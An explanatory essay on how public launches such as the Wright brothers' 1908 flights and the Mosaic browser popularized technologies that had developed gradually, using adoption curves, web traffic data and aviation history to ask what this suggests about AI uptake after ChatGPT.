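# Product launches that suddenly popularized gradually developed technologies, and what they suggest about AI

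## What does it mean for a slowly developed technology to become popular suddenly?

The usual examples of a technology that improved steadily for years and then changed the world suddenly are the Wright brothers' public flights of 1908, the Mosaic web browser of 1993 and Apple's iPhone of 2007. Each was a launch, meaning a public release or demonstration on a specific date that let outsiders see or use a technology. Each followed years of engineering that had drawn far less attention.

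People began to ask this question about artificial intelligence after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a type of language model that outside programmers could already use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). OpenAI admits in *AI for self empowerment* (2026) that the speed "shocked" it.

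The question has no clear answer until one says what is supposed to be steady and what is supposed to jump.

### Capability, awareness, uptake and impact

Writers on technology often conflate four quantities. Capability is what the best existing version of a technology can do, whether or not the public can use it. Public awareness is how many people know the technology exists and roughly what it can do. Uptake is how many people or organizations use it, and how much. Impact is the change this use causes in output, jobs, safety or daily life. Someone who says the web "exploded" in the 1990s could mean any of the last three, and evidence for one of them is poor evidence for another.

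The cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, shows how easily the measures can be confused. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a guide to the research group's study of abrupt technological progress, lists measures that a new gin might improve. The amount of cotton a gin can clean per minute under perfect laboratory conditions is a measure of capability, the prevalence of gins is a measure of uptake, and injuries to workers and the value of cotton are measures of impact. The list includes no measure of awareness, which is probably the hardest of the four to reconstruct after the fact.

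An invented example shows how a technology can improve steadily while its uptake jumps. Suppose a company makes a pocket device that translates speech. At first it mistranslates 20 sentences in every hundred, and its engineers reduce that number by two each year. A town has 1,000 shopkeepers, all of whom follow the device's progress. Fifty of them will buy one once it makes no more than 15 mistakes per hundred sentences, another 700 will wait until it makes no more than 10, and the last 250 until it makes no more than 3. After three years, the device makes 14 mistakes and 50 shopkeepers buy one. After four years, it makes 12 and nobody new buys one. After five years, it makes 10 and the number of users jumps from 50 to 750, although the device improved by the same amount that year as the year before.

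Now change one thing. No shopkeeper has heard of the device until the company demonstrates it at the town fair in the seventh year, by which time it makes 6 mistakes per hundred. Uptake goes from nothing to 750 in a week. The two sales charts look much alike, but a quality threshold produced the first jump and a demonstration produced the second. In the second story the device had also been good enough for most of the town for two years before anyone bought it. (Impact could come later in both. The shopkeepers' takings will not rise much until foreign visitors find out that they can now haggle.)

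Real buyers have another reason to hold back, even when they know about a product and it is good enough. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, a survey of how new technologies spread, points out that buyers are choosing between adopting now and deciding later. The benefits of a new technology arrive gradually over its life, but buyers spend much of the money, and especially the time needed to learn it, at the start and can't recover either. If the benefits are uncertain, waiting is often sensible, and unused capability can build up while buyers wait.

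OpenAI calls such a stock in AI a "capability overhang", but its use of the term mixes up the curves. *AI for self empowerment* compares capability with impact, defining the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), published the same month, compares capability with uptake, defining the overhang as the gap between what the tools can do and how an ordinary customer uses them. These gaps need not move together, since a firm could use every feature of a product daily and get little out of it.

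The second definition does bring out that adoption involves how much of a technology people use, as well as how many people use it. OpenAI found that 19 percent of people who used the paid business version of ChatGPT in a given month had never tried its data analysis feature, which a count of users would not show.

Both definitions assume that the unused capability is worth using, but the technology analyst Benedict Evans suspects that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product lacks a clear fit with what customers want (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI sells the product, so it has an interest in describing the problem as unused capability instead. The disagreement is partly about what counts as capability. In the invented town, customers cared about exactly what was measured, the number of mistakes per hundred sentences. Real measures seldom match customers' needs so well,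 and a system can do well on its maker's tests but be little help with a particular office's work.

The impact of AI, like that of any technology, is limited by how much people use it. Hall argues that innovation would have little social or economic effect without diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population. Diffusion can be slow. The AI company Anthropic notes in its *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) that the first mass-market personal computer reached early buyers in 1981, but most American homes did not have one for another twenty years. Firms that adopted computers then needed time to reorganize their work around them.

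### The S-shaped curve

Even without a product launch, adoption of a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. The share of possible users who have adopted it grows slowly at first, then faster and faster until about half of the eventual users have joined, then more slowly as it nears its final level.

The classic study concerns hybrid corn, seed that breeders produce by crossing genetically unlike plants. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) found the S shape almost everywhere in the United States that farmers adopted the seed, and also in the spread of combines and other farm machines. He could summarize each local curve with three numbers: when it began, how steep it was and where it levelled off. A steepness of 1.00 meant that hybrids went from 12 to 88 percent of an area's corn acreage in four years, and a steepness of 0.5 meant that this took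 eight years.

It is easy to see why the start was slow. Farmers doubted that the seed was any good, and almost none of them planted a whole crop with it on the first try. As more fields showed the difference, more neighbours had a reason to switch, until few were left who had not. (Economists have several competing formal models of this process, and they do not agree on what does the accelerating.)

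No single event launched hybrid corn, but its spread in the middle years would have looked sudden to anyone who had not been watching before. At Griliches's steepness of 1.00, an area goes from 20 to 80 percent in a little under three years. *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, by the sociologists Ryan and Gross, dates the seed's emergence from the experimental stage to about 1927 and its practically universal use in Iowa to a little over ten years later. The paper calls that surprisingly rapid, although some farmers had planted the seed a full decade before others.

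How sudden the change was also depends on the area being measured. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948, largely because breeders had to develop good hybrids for each locality separately. The national adoption curve combines these local curves, so it is less steep than the steepest of them. A fast start also does not guarantee near-universal adoption. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota they had levelled off at roughly 30 to 60 percent, because the seed was not profitable on much of that land.

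### The same growth on two charts

Early in an S-curve, the number of users tends to multiply by about the same factor in each period. This exponential growth is often mistaken for a sudden event because it looks like one on a linear chart, although it forms a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart.

Suppose a website's visits grow tenfold every year, from 10 a day to 10,000 a day after three years, and we plot them on a chart ten centimetres tall. On an ordinary (linear) chart, equal distances represent equal additions, so each centimetre represents another 1,000 visits a day. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so each tenfold increase takes up the same height.

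| Year | Visits a day | Height on the ordinary chart | Height on the logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.01 cm | 0 cm |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 cm | 3.3 cm |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 cm | 6.7 cm |
| 3 | 10,000 | 10 cm | 10 cm |

Growth that appears as two flat years and then a sudden jump on the ordinary chart is a straight line on the logarithmic chart. The jump also moves depending on when the ordinary chart is drawn. If it is redrawn a year later, when visits have reached 100,000, the earlier rise to 10,000 is only one centimetre high, and a new jump appears to the right of it. People who look for the cause of the takeoff will therefore tend to credit whatever happened most recently.

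In *The World Wide Web*, Berners-Lee (1996), the web's inventor, reported that the load on the first web server grew tenfold each year from 1991 to 1994. He called the growth "clearly an explosion" but could not pick out any date as more significant than the rest. Awareness of the web spread less evenly, and in a short memoir with the same main title, Berners-Lee (1998) recalled that academia was taking notice in 1992 and industry in 1993. A technology whose use grows at a constant rate will eventually become too big for a given group to ignore, and to that group it will seem to have appeared suddenly.

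Logarithmic charts can also mislead, by making a large effect easy to overlook. If a launch doubled the website's traffic overnight, the chart above would show a step of just one centimetre. A launch's effect may appear as a step like this or as a lasting change in the line's slope. A line that stays straight through the launch date is a sign that the launch affected that particular quantity less than people remember.

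### Testing a historical case

To judge whether a launch made a technology popular, we first need to know what existed before it, which is usually quite a lot. AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* reports that lesser-known advances preceded many of the famous ones, and that first versions are almost always of very little practical use. These are one researcher's impressions from a set of cases, and the explanations offered are speculative, so they are only a reason to look for predecessors. Hybrid corn fits them well enough. Serious research began in the first years of the twentieth century and breeders had the modern method by 1918, but commercial planting didn't begin on any scale until the early 1930s.

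A launch may bring better capability or a lower price, but it may bring neither. Hall recounts five attributes that the sociologist Everett Rogers thought would sway a potential adopter, including how easily a person can try the technology and how easily they can judge the result. A free download or a public demonstration can make both much easier while the underlying technology stays the same. In that case, awareness and uptake jump, but capability should show no matching jump.

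The third question, which takes the most work to answer, is which measure changed and by how much compared with its earlier trend. AI Impacts measures the change in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts calls such a jump a discontinuity, and notes those above ten years and, as a separate class, those above a hundred.

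The size of a discontinuity depends on the trend one assumes. Suppose the invented website grows twentyfold in its fourth year, from 10,000 visits a day to 200,000. If we assume it would have kept growing tenfold a year, it made 1.3 years of progress in one, a discontinuity of about four months. If we assume it would have kept adding 9,000 daily visits a year, as it did the year before, the discontinuity is twenty years. AI Impacts leans towards the exponential trend in doubtful cases. That seems right, but it makes the ten-year threshold unreasonably high for anything that grows fast, since ten extra years of tenfold growth would be a ten-billion-fold increase. For the web or for AI, the size of the jump is more informative than whether it meets the threshold.

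A new product is also hard to judge because its sales have no earlier trend, and AI Impacts does not score a data point unless at least two others precede it. The fair comparison is then with the whole category, such as all smartphones. Even within one category, how sudden the growth looks can depend on the measure. The web's share of traffic on the main American research network rose from 0.1 to 1 percent between March and September 1993, according to *A Little History of the World Wide Web*, a chronology from W3C, the web's standards body. That share grew tenfold in six months, while the load on the first web server was taking a year to grow by the same factor.

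The last question is what else happened at the time. Early versions of Mosaic came out in the spring of 1993, and in April of that year CERN, the European physics laboratory where the web began, declared that anyone could use the technology without paying. A rise that follows both events does not by itself show which of them caused it. To separate their effects, one can look for a place or group that got one change without the other, or for growth that began before either. If neither turns up, the launch may have mattered, but nobody can now work out how much.

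## What did the Wright brothers' public flights of 1908 change?

The Wright brothers' public flights of 1908 changed what people knew about the aeroplane much more than the aeroplane itself. Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903, and by October 1905 they could stay in the air for more than half an hour, but few people outside Dayton, Ohio, saw them do it. Most of the world learned that the aeroplane worked from Wilbur's flights near Le Mans in France, which began on 8 August 1908, and from Orville's at Fort Myer, near Washington, a month later. The machine Wilbur flew in France had spent most of the previous year in storage at Le Havre.

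### A practical machine by 1905

The brothers thought the unsolved part of flying was balance. Earlier glider pilots, such as Otto Lilienthal, who died in a crash in 1896, had balanced by shifting their bodies. *The Early History of the Airplane* (Wright and Wright, 2008), a reissue that includes the brothers' 1908 magazine article, explains that they rejected this method because gusts push harder on a bigger wing, but the pilot has no more weight to shift. They decided the pilot should twist the wings instead. Twisting, or warping, sets the wing on one side at a steeper angle to the air than the other, so one side lifts more and the machine rolls (tilts about the line from nose to tail).

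Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 lifted less than the brothers had calculated from the published tables of air pressure, so they measured nearly 50 wing shapes themselves to replace the tables. The second glider also turned the wrong way, because the wing at the steeper angle met more resistance, slowed down and sank when it should have risen. They fixed this with a movable rudder that worked together with the warping. In the autumn of 1902 they made almost 1,000 glides. On 17 December 1903, at Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, their first machine with an engine made four flights, the shortest lasting 12 seconds and the longest 59.

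In 1904 the Wright brothers could barely fly. Renstrom (2003), in *Wilbur & Orville Wright*, a day-by-day chronology that NASA reissued, counts 105 starts that year, totalling 49 minutes in the air. Wilbur flew the first full circle that September, and the best flight of the year lasted five minutes. The new machine sometimes tipped over sideways in a turn whatever the pilot did, and the brothers did not completely fix this until the end of September 1905. Their flights then quickly got longer. Wilbur flew for 18 minutes on 26 September, Orville for 26 minutes on 3 October, and Wilbur for 39 minutes and 24 miles on 5 October, nearly eight times as long as their best flight of 1904. If the aeroplane's capability jumped suddenly, it did so that autumn, in a meadow outside Dayton that electric trams passed every hour.

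### Why the brothers stopped flying

The brothers did not fly between October 1905 and May 1908. In their article, they blamed the people who had started coming to watch. Tom Crouch, a Wright biographer, gives a commercial reason in Air & Space's *1908*. He says the brothers feared copying and would not show the machine without a patent and a signed sales contract. The contract seems to have mattered more than the patent. The US Patent Office granted the patent in May 1906, and six months later the brothers announced that they still would not fly in public because this would jeopardize their negotiations.

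Buyers wanted things in the opposite order. The British War Office asked for its attaché to see the machine fly. The US Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification wrote in January 1905 that the machine did not seem to have reached practical operation, and that October it asked for drawings. The brothers were willing to go unpaid until the machine had passed a trial flight, but they wanted a signature first. A contract to supply the French army for a million francs ($200,000) lapsed in the spring of 1906, and months of talks in Paris and Berlin in 1907 produced no sale. (Van Hare (2016), in *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, repeats the popular story that the US Army never answered the brothers' letter. Renstrom lists several answers, all of them discouraging.)

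The deadlock ended in early 1908, when the US War Department accepted the brothers' bid of $25,000, a quarter of what they had asked the previous May, and the French financier Lazare Weiller agreed to form a company to exploit their French patents. Both deals required successful demonstration flights. The famous flights that followed were therefore acceptance tests, and their timing depended more on the brothers' lawyers and agents than on any technical advance.

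### Why so few people believed them

Newspapers had covered the early flights badly. Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* recounts that the day after the 59-second flight, the *Virginian-Pilot* printed an invented story about a flight of three miles. In the spring of 1904 the brothers invited every Dayton newspaper to watch their new machine. About a dozen reporters came and saw it slide off the end of its track, and those who returned the next day saw it glide 60 feet. When the flights later grew to several minutes, reporters knew that airships had stayed up longer and did not see how the Wrights' flights were different. The first eyewitness report of a powered flight appeared in January 1905 in *Gleanings in Bee Culture*, a beekeepers' magazine.

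French doubts were partly patriotic. According to Simanaitis's *The Fervor of French Flyers, 1898*, the engineer Victor Tatin told the Aéro-Club in Paris early in 1904 that the reports from Kitty Hawk were "incomplete and often contradictory". He was also outraged that history might credit Americans with the success of a French idea.

*Scientific American* argued more soundly in January 1906 that if anyone had flown 24 miles near a fairly large American town, the country's enterprising reporters would have found out and published it everywhere. (Smithsonian magazine and Van Hare both date the article to January 1905, which cannot be right because it discusses flights from that autumn.) This is usually a good inference, but it was wrong here because local reporters had already come, watched a failed attempt and gone home. A month later the *New York Herald* called the brothers "either fliers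 or liars", according to Air & Space's *The Airplane Changed Our Idea of the World*.

Good evidence that the Wrights had flown was available well before Le Mans, however. On 30 November 1905 Frank Lahm, an American balloonist in Paris, cabled a relative in Ohio to ask whether the reports were true. The relative interviewed witnesses in Dayton a few days later, replied that the claims were "fully verified", and wrote a letter with his findings. Lahm read the letter aloud to the Aéro-Club's aviation committee, whose members argued about whether to believe it. By April 1906 *Scientific American* had sent a questionnaire to 17 eyewitnesses and published the results. A careful reader of the specialist press could have been fairly sure by then. Testimony convinced some specialists but not the French, and most of the public never came across it.

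### What other fliers could do by July 1908

Meanwhile Europeans were making flights that anyone could watch. On 23 October 1906 the Brazilian-born Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 197 feet in front of a large crowd in Paris, the first powered flight in Europe. Wilbur had flown more than 600 times as far a year earlier. The British historian Charles Gibbs-Smith points out in *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* (American Heritage, 1960) that no European pioneer built a machine that could stay up for a full minute until November 1907.

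Progress then sped up. On 13 January 1908, Henri Farman won a prize of 50,000 francs by flying a one-kilometre circuit near Paris. Official observers certified the flight (IRSEM, 2025). In the United States, Glenn Curtiss flew the *June Bug* almost a mile on 4 July, staying up for 1 minute 42.5 seconds.

The French machines were still poor at turning. Gibbs-Smith thinks the success of the motor car led French designers to imagine the aeroplane as a car with wings, which a chauffeur would drive off the ground and steer. Their pilots feared that a tilted machine would crash, so they kept the wings level and turned with the rudder alone, which made the aeroplane skid. A pilot who can control roll can instead bank, tilting the machine into the turn so that part of the wings' lift pulls it round.

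European machines did have the clear advantage of taking off under their own power, whereas the Wrights launched theirs from a rail, usually with the help of a falling weight. European competitions often required an unaided takeoff.

### Le Mans and Fort Myer

Wilbur's first flight at the Hunaudières racecourse on 8 August 1908 lasted 1 minute 45 seconds, two and a half seconds longer than Curtiss's flight the month before. The time in the air can't explain the reaction. (Simanaitis dates the flight to 9 August, and Van Hare puts Orville at the controls. Renstrom, Crouch and Gibbs-Smith all have Wilbur flying on the 8th, and Orville was in Dayton, building parts.)

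Wilbur's turns impressed the experts. *He Flies!*, part of an online biography of the brothers, describes four steeply banked turns, with none of the flat skidding that the French were used to. Most of the crowd came from Le Mans and the surrounding countryside, but members of the Aéro-Club and reporters from Paris were also in the stands. Louis Blériot, one of France's leading builders, said that "Monsieur Wright has us all in his hands." Ernest Archdeacon, who had been among the loudest doubters, wrote that Europeans had accused the brothers of bluffing for too long, and that he was glad to be one of the first to make amends. A week later The Spectator (1908) reported that Wilbur could fly figures of eight, had risen to 90 feet and almost always landed where he had started.

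The brothers' flights then grew longer. Orville's first flight at Fort Myer, on 3 September, lasted just over a minute. On 9 September he made flights of 57 and 62 minutes, and on the 12th he circled the field 71 times in 74 minutes. Five days later a propeller blade broke and his machine fell from about 75 feet, injuring him badly and killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, the first person to die in an aeroplane crash. Wilbur kept flying in France, where by the end of the year he had made more than 100 flights and carried passengers about 60 times.

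| Date | Pilot | Distance | Who was watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1903 | Wilbur Wright | 0.26 km | Five local people |
| 9 November 1904 | Wilbur Wright | 4.4 km | No public audience |
| 5 October 1905 | Wilbur Wright | 39 km | Neighbours and a small crowd |
| 23 October 1906 | Santos-Dumont | 0.06 km | A large Paris crowd |
| 13 January 1908 | Farman | 1 km | Official observers |
| 21 September 1908 | Wilbur Wright | 67 km | The public, with the US ambassador |
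| 31 December 1908 | Wilbur Wright | 125 km | The public, in a prize contest |

The Wrights' best distance grew about seventeenfold in 1904 and ninefold in 1905, but only about threefold over the next three years, and they did not fly for two of those years. Someone who did not believe the first three rows instead saw the best flight grow from one kilometre in January 1908 to 125 kilometres by December.

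### Records, crowds and pilots to the end of 1910

French fliers took the records back within a year. Blériot crossed the English Channel on 25 July 1909. In late August, 23 aircraft competed at Reims in the first international air meeting, where Farman flew 180 kilometres round a closed circuit, according to the RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1909*. In October, 34 aeroplane builders took part in a Paris exhibition.

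Awareness of airplanes spread much further than their use. More than half a million people watched the Reims meeting, according to *Aviation Developers Worldwide* (Sollinger, 2023), a statistical study of early fliers and builders. A ten-day meeting in Los Angeles in January 1910 drew more than 250,000. Still, only hundreds of people could fly. A register that two British authors compiled at the time lists 691 people who had learned by early March 1911. Some contemporaries put the figure above 3,000, but the compilers thought this too high.

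Licences give a partial check. Maisons de Champagne, a champagne producers' website with a list of early pilots, counts 354 French licences for 1909 and 1910 together. Splitting that total by year would be risky, because IRSEM says the Aéro-Club awarded its first sixteen aeroplane licences on 1 January 1910, to established pilots who did not have to take a test, while Grace's Guide's *1909 Aviators Certificates* lists 18 registrations dated 1909. American licences are an even less useful measure of flying, because many Americans evidently flew without one. According to Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines*, the Aero Club of America had reached only licence number 37 by August 1911, yet Sollinger found more fliers and builders active in the United States between 1900 and 1914 than in any other country except France.

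No comparable count exists for the start of 1908, but only a handful of pilots could then complete a circle in public. Uptake rose sharply over the next three years, but only among enthusiasts, competitors and a few armies. For almost everyone else, the aeroplane was still something to watch.

### Proof or instruction?

Wilbur's flights proved that a pilot could fully control an aeroplane in the air, and they showed other people how to do it. Both could have helped European builders.

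The Wrights' method was already public by 1908. Octave Chanute, an engineer and friend of the brothers, had lectured in Paris on their gliders in 1903. The French authorities published the Wrights' basic patent in September 1904, and the magazine *L'Aérophile* printed it in January 1906. French builders had a description of wing warping more than two years before Le Mans but made little good use of it. Gibbs-Smith says they misread the clues, failed to match the Wrights' gliding and concluded that the brothers had achieved nothing important.

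French builders acted quickly after the demonstration. Farman fitted his biplane with ailerons, hinged wing flaps that control roll as warping the wings does. The French Antoinette monoplanes of 1909 used ailerons or warping. The written description had already been available, so the demonstration mostly added proof that the method worked. People will put up with a lot of trouble to copy something they know works, and the flights at Le Mans showed them which of the many ideas in the aviation press was worth it.

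The two effects overlap. A patent can show how the wires run but not how steeply a pilot may safely bank. Chanute had described the technique without fully understanding it, but anyone in the stands at Le Mans could see it in use. The brothers also passed on their method directly. Wilbur began training the first of three French pupils in October 1908, a French Wright company started in November, and in March 1909 the British firm Short Brothers contracted to build six Wright machines. Far fewer people learned this way than by watching the flights and then changing their own designs.

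### How much did European aviation owe to the Wrights?

Gibbs-Smith gives the Wrights nearly all the credit. In his account, the French had floundered for six years, and nobody came close to matching the brothers until 1909, "and then only as a result of the Wrights' example". He later argued this at length in *Rebirth of European aviation 1902-1908* (1974).

Sollinger's account largely leaves out the Wrights' public flights. Sollinger writes that aviation did not advance immediately after Kitty Hawk, and that the breakthrough came when Farman, Blériot, Gabriel Voisin and Robert Esnault-Pelterie built machines with partly new technology. Sollinger singles out two events, Farman's circular flight and Blériot's Channel crossing. The later market fits this view. Of the roughly 6,850 aeroplanes in use before August 1914 whose maker is known, Farman built 14 percent, Blériot 12 percent and the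 Wrights 3 percent.

But market shares can't show where the control method came from. A Farman biplane counts as French in these figures even if Farman added its ailerons after watching Wilbur fly. The claim that little followed Kitty Hawk is also hard to reconcile with a 39-minute flight in 1905, unless one counts only what the public could see.

But Gibbs-Smith's "only" is too strong. On 6 September 1908 the French pilot Léon Delagrange flew for just under 30 minutes, longer than Wilbur had yet flown in France, though Wilbur took the French record from him ten days later. Delagrange's flight came four weeks after Wilbur's first at Le Mans, probably too soon for him to have rebuilt his machine around what he had learned there, so European endurance was improving without the Wrights' help. The English aerodynamicist Frederick Lanchester thought the Wright machine so crude that it was almost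 surprising it held together, and he preferred the Voisin as a piece of engineering.

Curtiss's *June Bug* is weak evidence that others would have found roll control on their own, even though it had ailerons before Wilbur flew in France. In January 1908 Selfridge, then secretary of the group that built the *June Bug*, wrote to the Wrights for technical data, which they sent. By July Orville was complaining to Curtiss that the ailerons infringed the Wrights' patent.

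Most likely, the Wrights gave Europe roll control, and the confidence to use it, earlier than it would otherwise have had them, and French builders then had more commercial success with it than the Wrights did. We can only guess how much earlier. In under two years, the French had gone from flying 60 metres to flying for half an hour while making flat, skidding turns, and they would surely have become dissatisfied with those turns before long.

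## Did Mosaic start the web's rapid growth or join it?

Mosaic joined growth that had already begun. Before Mosaic existed, requests to the first World Wide Web server were growing about tenfold a year, and web traffic on the main American network was already multiplying when Mosaic 1.0 came out in April 1993. But Mosaic's programmers had been giving away test versions since January, and those may well have sped up the growth. The early numbers are too small and rough to show by how much.

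Like Wilbur Wright's flights in France, Mosaic showed the public something that specialists already had. Hardly any of Wilbur's spectators acquired an aeroplane, but anyone with a suitable computer and an internet connection could download Mosaic for free and use it the same day. Mosaic could therefore also increase web use directly.

### From hypertext to graphical browsers

The internet, which links separate computer networks through shared rules, is older than the web. By 1990 researchers were using it for email, logging in to distant machines and copying files with a program called FTP, but finding anything on it was hard.

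Hypertext, or documents joined by links that a reader can follow, is older too. Ted Nelson coined the word in 1965. In March 1989 Berners-Lee, then at CERN, proposed running hypertext over a network. According to CERN's *A short history of the Web*, he had the first server (which sends out pages) and the first browser (which fetches and displays them) working by the end of 1990. That browser ran only on the NeXT, an uncommon make of computer. A student, Nicola Pellow, wrote another that ran on almost any computer but worked one line of text at a time.

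Other people then wrote graphical browsers for the Unix workstations that universities and laboratories used. W3C dates the Finnish browser Erwise to April 1992 and Pei Wei's Viola to May. By January 1993, Tony Johnson at the Stanford accelerator laboratory had written Midas, and CERN was testing a browser for the Macintosh. About 50 web servers were known at the time.

Mosaic came directly out of this work. According to Living Internet, staff at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, downloaded Viola and used it to show colleagues the web. Two of those colleagues, Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina, then started writing their own browser.

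### What Mosaic added

*NCSA X Mosaic 0.5 released* (Andreessen, 1993) announced the first test version on 23 January 1993, for three makes of Unix workstation. Two days later Berners-Lee (1993) replied that having it "self-contained in one file makes life a lot easier". Version 1.0 followed on 21 April, and NCSA supplied ready-to-run copies for five kinds of workstation, so users did not have to build the program themselves.

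Mosaic also put pictures on the page beside the text. MacManus writes in *1993* that browsers had until then opened each picture in a separate window. Andreessen proposed the change in February and put it straight into Mosaic. Mosaic's lead was short, because Berners-Lee pointed out in April that an unreleased version of Viola could do the same.

Most computer owners had a Windows PC or a Macintosh, and sources differ on when Mosaic became available for them. W3C gives September 1993 for working versions on both, and NCSA's user's guide gives the autumn. *Mosaic (web browser)*, an archived Wikipedia article, lists Windows test versions from June and version 1.0 on 11 November. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *NCSA Web browser 'Mosaic' was catalyst for Internet growth* gives December for both. Most of these dates are consistent if the writers were counting different versions, but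 December is probably too late.

Pictures aside, Mosaic did more to make the web easy to try than to extend what it could do. Gopher, a system from the University of Minnesota, already arranged the internet's documents in menus before Mosaic, and early in 1993 it carried far more traffic than the web. The News Bureau's article quotes Michelle Butler, a manager at NCSA, who mistakenly recalled that before Mosaic there was no way to search the internet or list what was on it.

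The article also reports more than a million downloads within a year. One user could account for several of these, since people download a program again when a new version appears. *How popular is the Web?* (Hughes, 1994) estimated only 250,000 to 500,000 active web users in May 1994.

### Matthew Gray's count of websites

The usual evidence for a boom is a count of websites by Matthew Gray, then a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In spring 1993 he wrote the Wanderer, a program that followed links from page to page and collected the sites it found, and he ran it regularly from June (Gray, 1996, *Credits and Background*). *Web Growth Summary* (Gray, 1996) lists the results beside the web's share of traffic on NSFNET, the US National Science Foundation's network and the internet's main backbone until 1995.

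The doubling times below are calculated from the site counts. For example, between June and December 1993 the number of sites grew by a factor of 4.8, which is 2.26 doublings. Six months divided by 2.26 gives a doubling time of 2.7 months.

| Month | Websites | Doubling time since last count | Share of sites ending in .com | Web's share of NSFNET traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 130 | – | 1.5% | 0.5% |
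| December 1993 | 623 | 2.7 months | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| June 1994 | 2,738 | 2.8 months | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| December 1994 | 10,022 | 3.2 months | 18.3% | 16.0% |
| June 1995 | 23,500 | 4.9 months | 31.3% | 23.9% (in March) |
| January 1996 | 100,000 | 3.4 months | 50.0% | – |

The last row is uncertain. In SIGCIS's *Origin of "Hobbes" figures for Web server growth during the 1990s*, a discussion among historians of computing, Thomas Haigh notes that another of Gray's pages shows the regular runs ending in June 1995, so the round figure of 100,000 must be an estimate. If it is too high, the apparent speed-up at the end of the table may not be real.

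The counts in the earlier rows are rough too, because a program that follows links can't find a site nobody links to, and because Gray improved the Wanderer between counts. In mid-May 1994, a similar program at the University of Washington found more than 3,800 sites, about a thousand more than Gray found in June.

The bigger problem for judging Mosaic is that Gray's first count came two months after version 1.0 and five months after the first test version, so the counts can't show what either release changed. They do span the release of the Windows and Macintosh versions, and the number of sites grew no faster afterwards. But this is weak evidence, because those versions mostly brought in readers rather than publishers, and Gray counted sites.

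### Growth before Mosaic

CERN's first server, which has the longest record, received about 100 requests a day in August 1991 and about 1,000 a year later, according to Scientific American's *Facts about the Web's Creation*. Berners-Lee reported steady tenfold growth each year, which works out to one doubling every 3.6 months, with no change of pace at any release of Mosaic.

But this one server is a poor measure of the whole web's growth. It was nearly the entire web in 1991 but only one site among thousands by 1994, so if its load grew at a constant rate, use of the whole web was probably speeding up. Measured load also grows more slowly than demand when a server can't answer every request. W3C's *Migrating info.cern.ch to a multiple-host platform* describes the original machine as extremely overloaded before CERN replaced it in November 1993, and the replacement was overloaded by the following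 summer.

*Growth Trends in Wide-Area TCP Connections* (Paxson, 1994) recorded connections between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California and the outside internet during eight month-long periods from November 1990 to April 1994. From the spring of 1992 to the spring of 1994, web connections grew about 300-fold a year, doubling roughly every six weeks, while Gopher connections grew about 40-fold a year. The laboratory's staff grew by only 2 percent a year, so most of the growth came from the same people using the internet more.

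Five of the recordings contain web traffic. Two date from 1992, before anyone could download Mosaic, and a third dates from the weeks between Mosaic's first test version and version 1.0. Paxson describes a single fast rise across all five, which alone would suggest that Mosaic made little difference at Berkeley.

However, growing 300-fold a year for two years means growing 90,000-fold in total, so the first of these recordings probably captured only a handful of web connections. A few curious physicists could have produced the early growth by themselves. Nearly any new service grows explosively from so small a start, and the growth often stops. Paxson points out that traffic from X11, a system for displaying windows across a network, had grown more than tenfold a year until late 1992 and then levelled off.

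### The jump of March 1993

The best place to look for a bend in the web's growth curve is NSFNET's monthly traffic figures. *Long-term traffic aspects of the NSFNET*, by Claffy, Polyzos and Braun, explains that the network's equipment sampled every fiftieth packet (the small unit in which the internet carries data) and sorted the samples by port, a number that usually identifies the service.

Torkington (1993), in *usage stats*, told the web's mailing list that use of the web had risen by 2,800 percent between December and March, while use of Gopher had risen by 65 percent. The message was dated 19 April 1993, two days before the release of Mosaic 1.0. The figures came from Rich Wiggins, who coordinated Gopher at Michigan State University and later charted the web's packets by month. *PS chart* (Wiggins, 1993) shows almost no traffic in January and February, a severalfold rise in March,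 and then roughly a doubling every month until June.

*Latest NSFnet trends* (Berners-Lee, 1993) includes a message from Wiggins that puts the web's share of all packets at 0.066 percent in April and 0.143 percent in May. In June the share was 0.276 percent. Multiplying these shares by the monthly totals from the North American network operators' group (NANOG, 1995) gives about 21 million, 42 million and 87 million web packets.

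So the steepest rise came about a month after the first test version and a month before version 1.0. Traffic doubled each month on both sides of the April release, with no bend there at all. It then grew more slowly. Sanders (1994), in *WWW packet count info and history*, put the web at 5.1 billion packets for September 1994, which is 58 times the June 1993 figure. That works out at one doubling every two and a half months. (Sanders thought it was nearer four, but these two figures imply faster growth.)

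The jump of March 1993 fits the idea that Mosaic's test versions started the web's rapid growth, but it began from a very low level. At these levels, one program could distort a small site's figures. The programmer Guido van Rossum found that an automated program from NCSA had raised the load on one server in early April from about 20 requests a day to more than a thousand. Andreessen (1993) at first denied responsibility, then conceded that Bina had been working on network-scanning tools.

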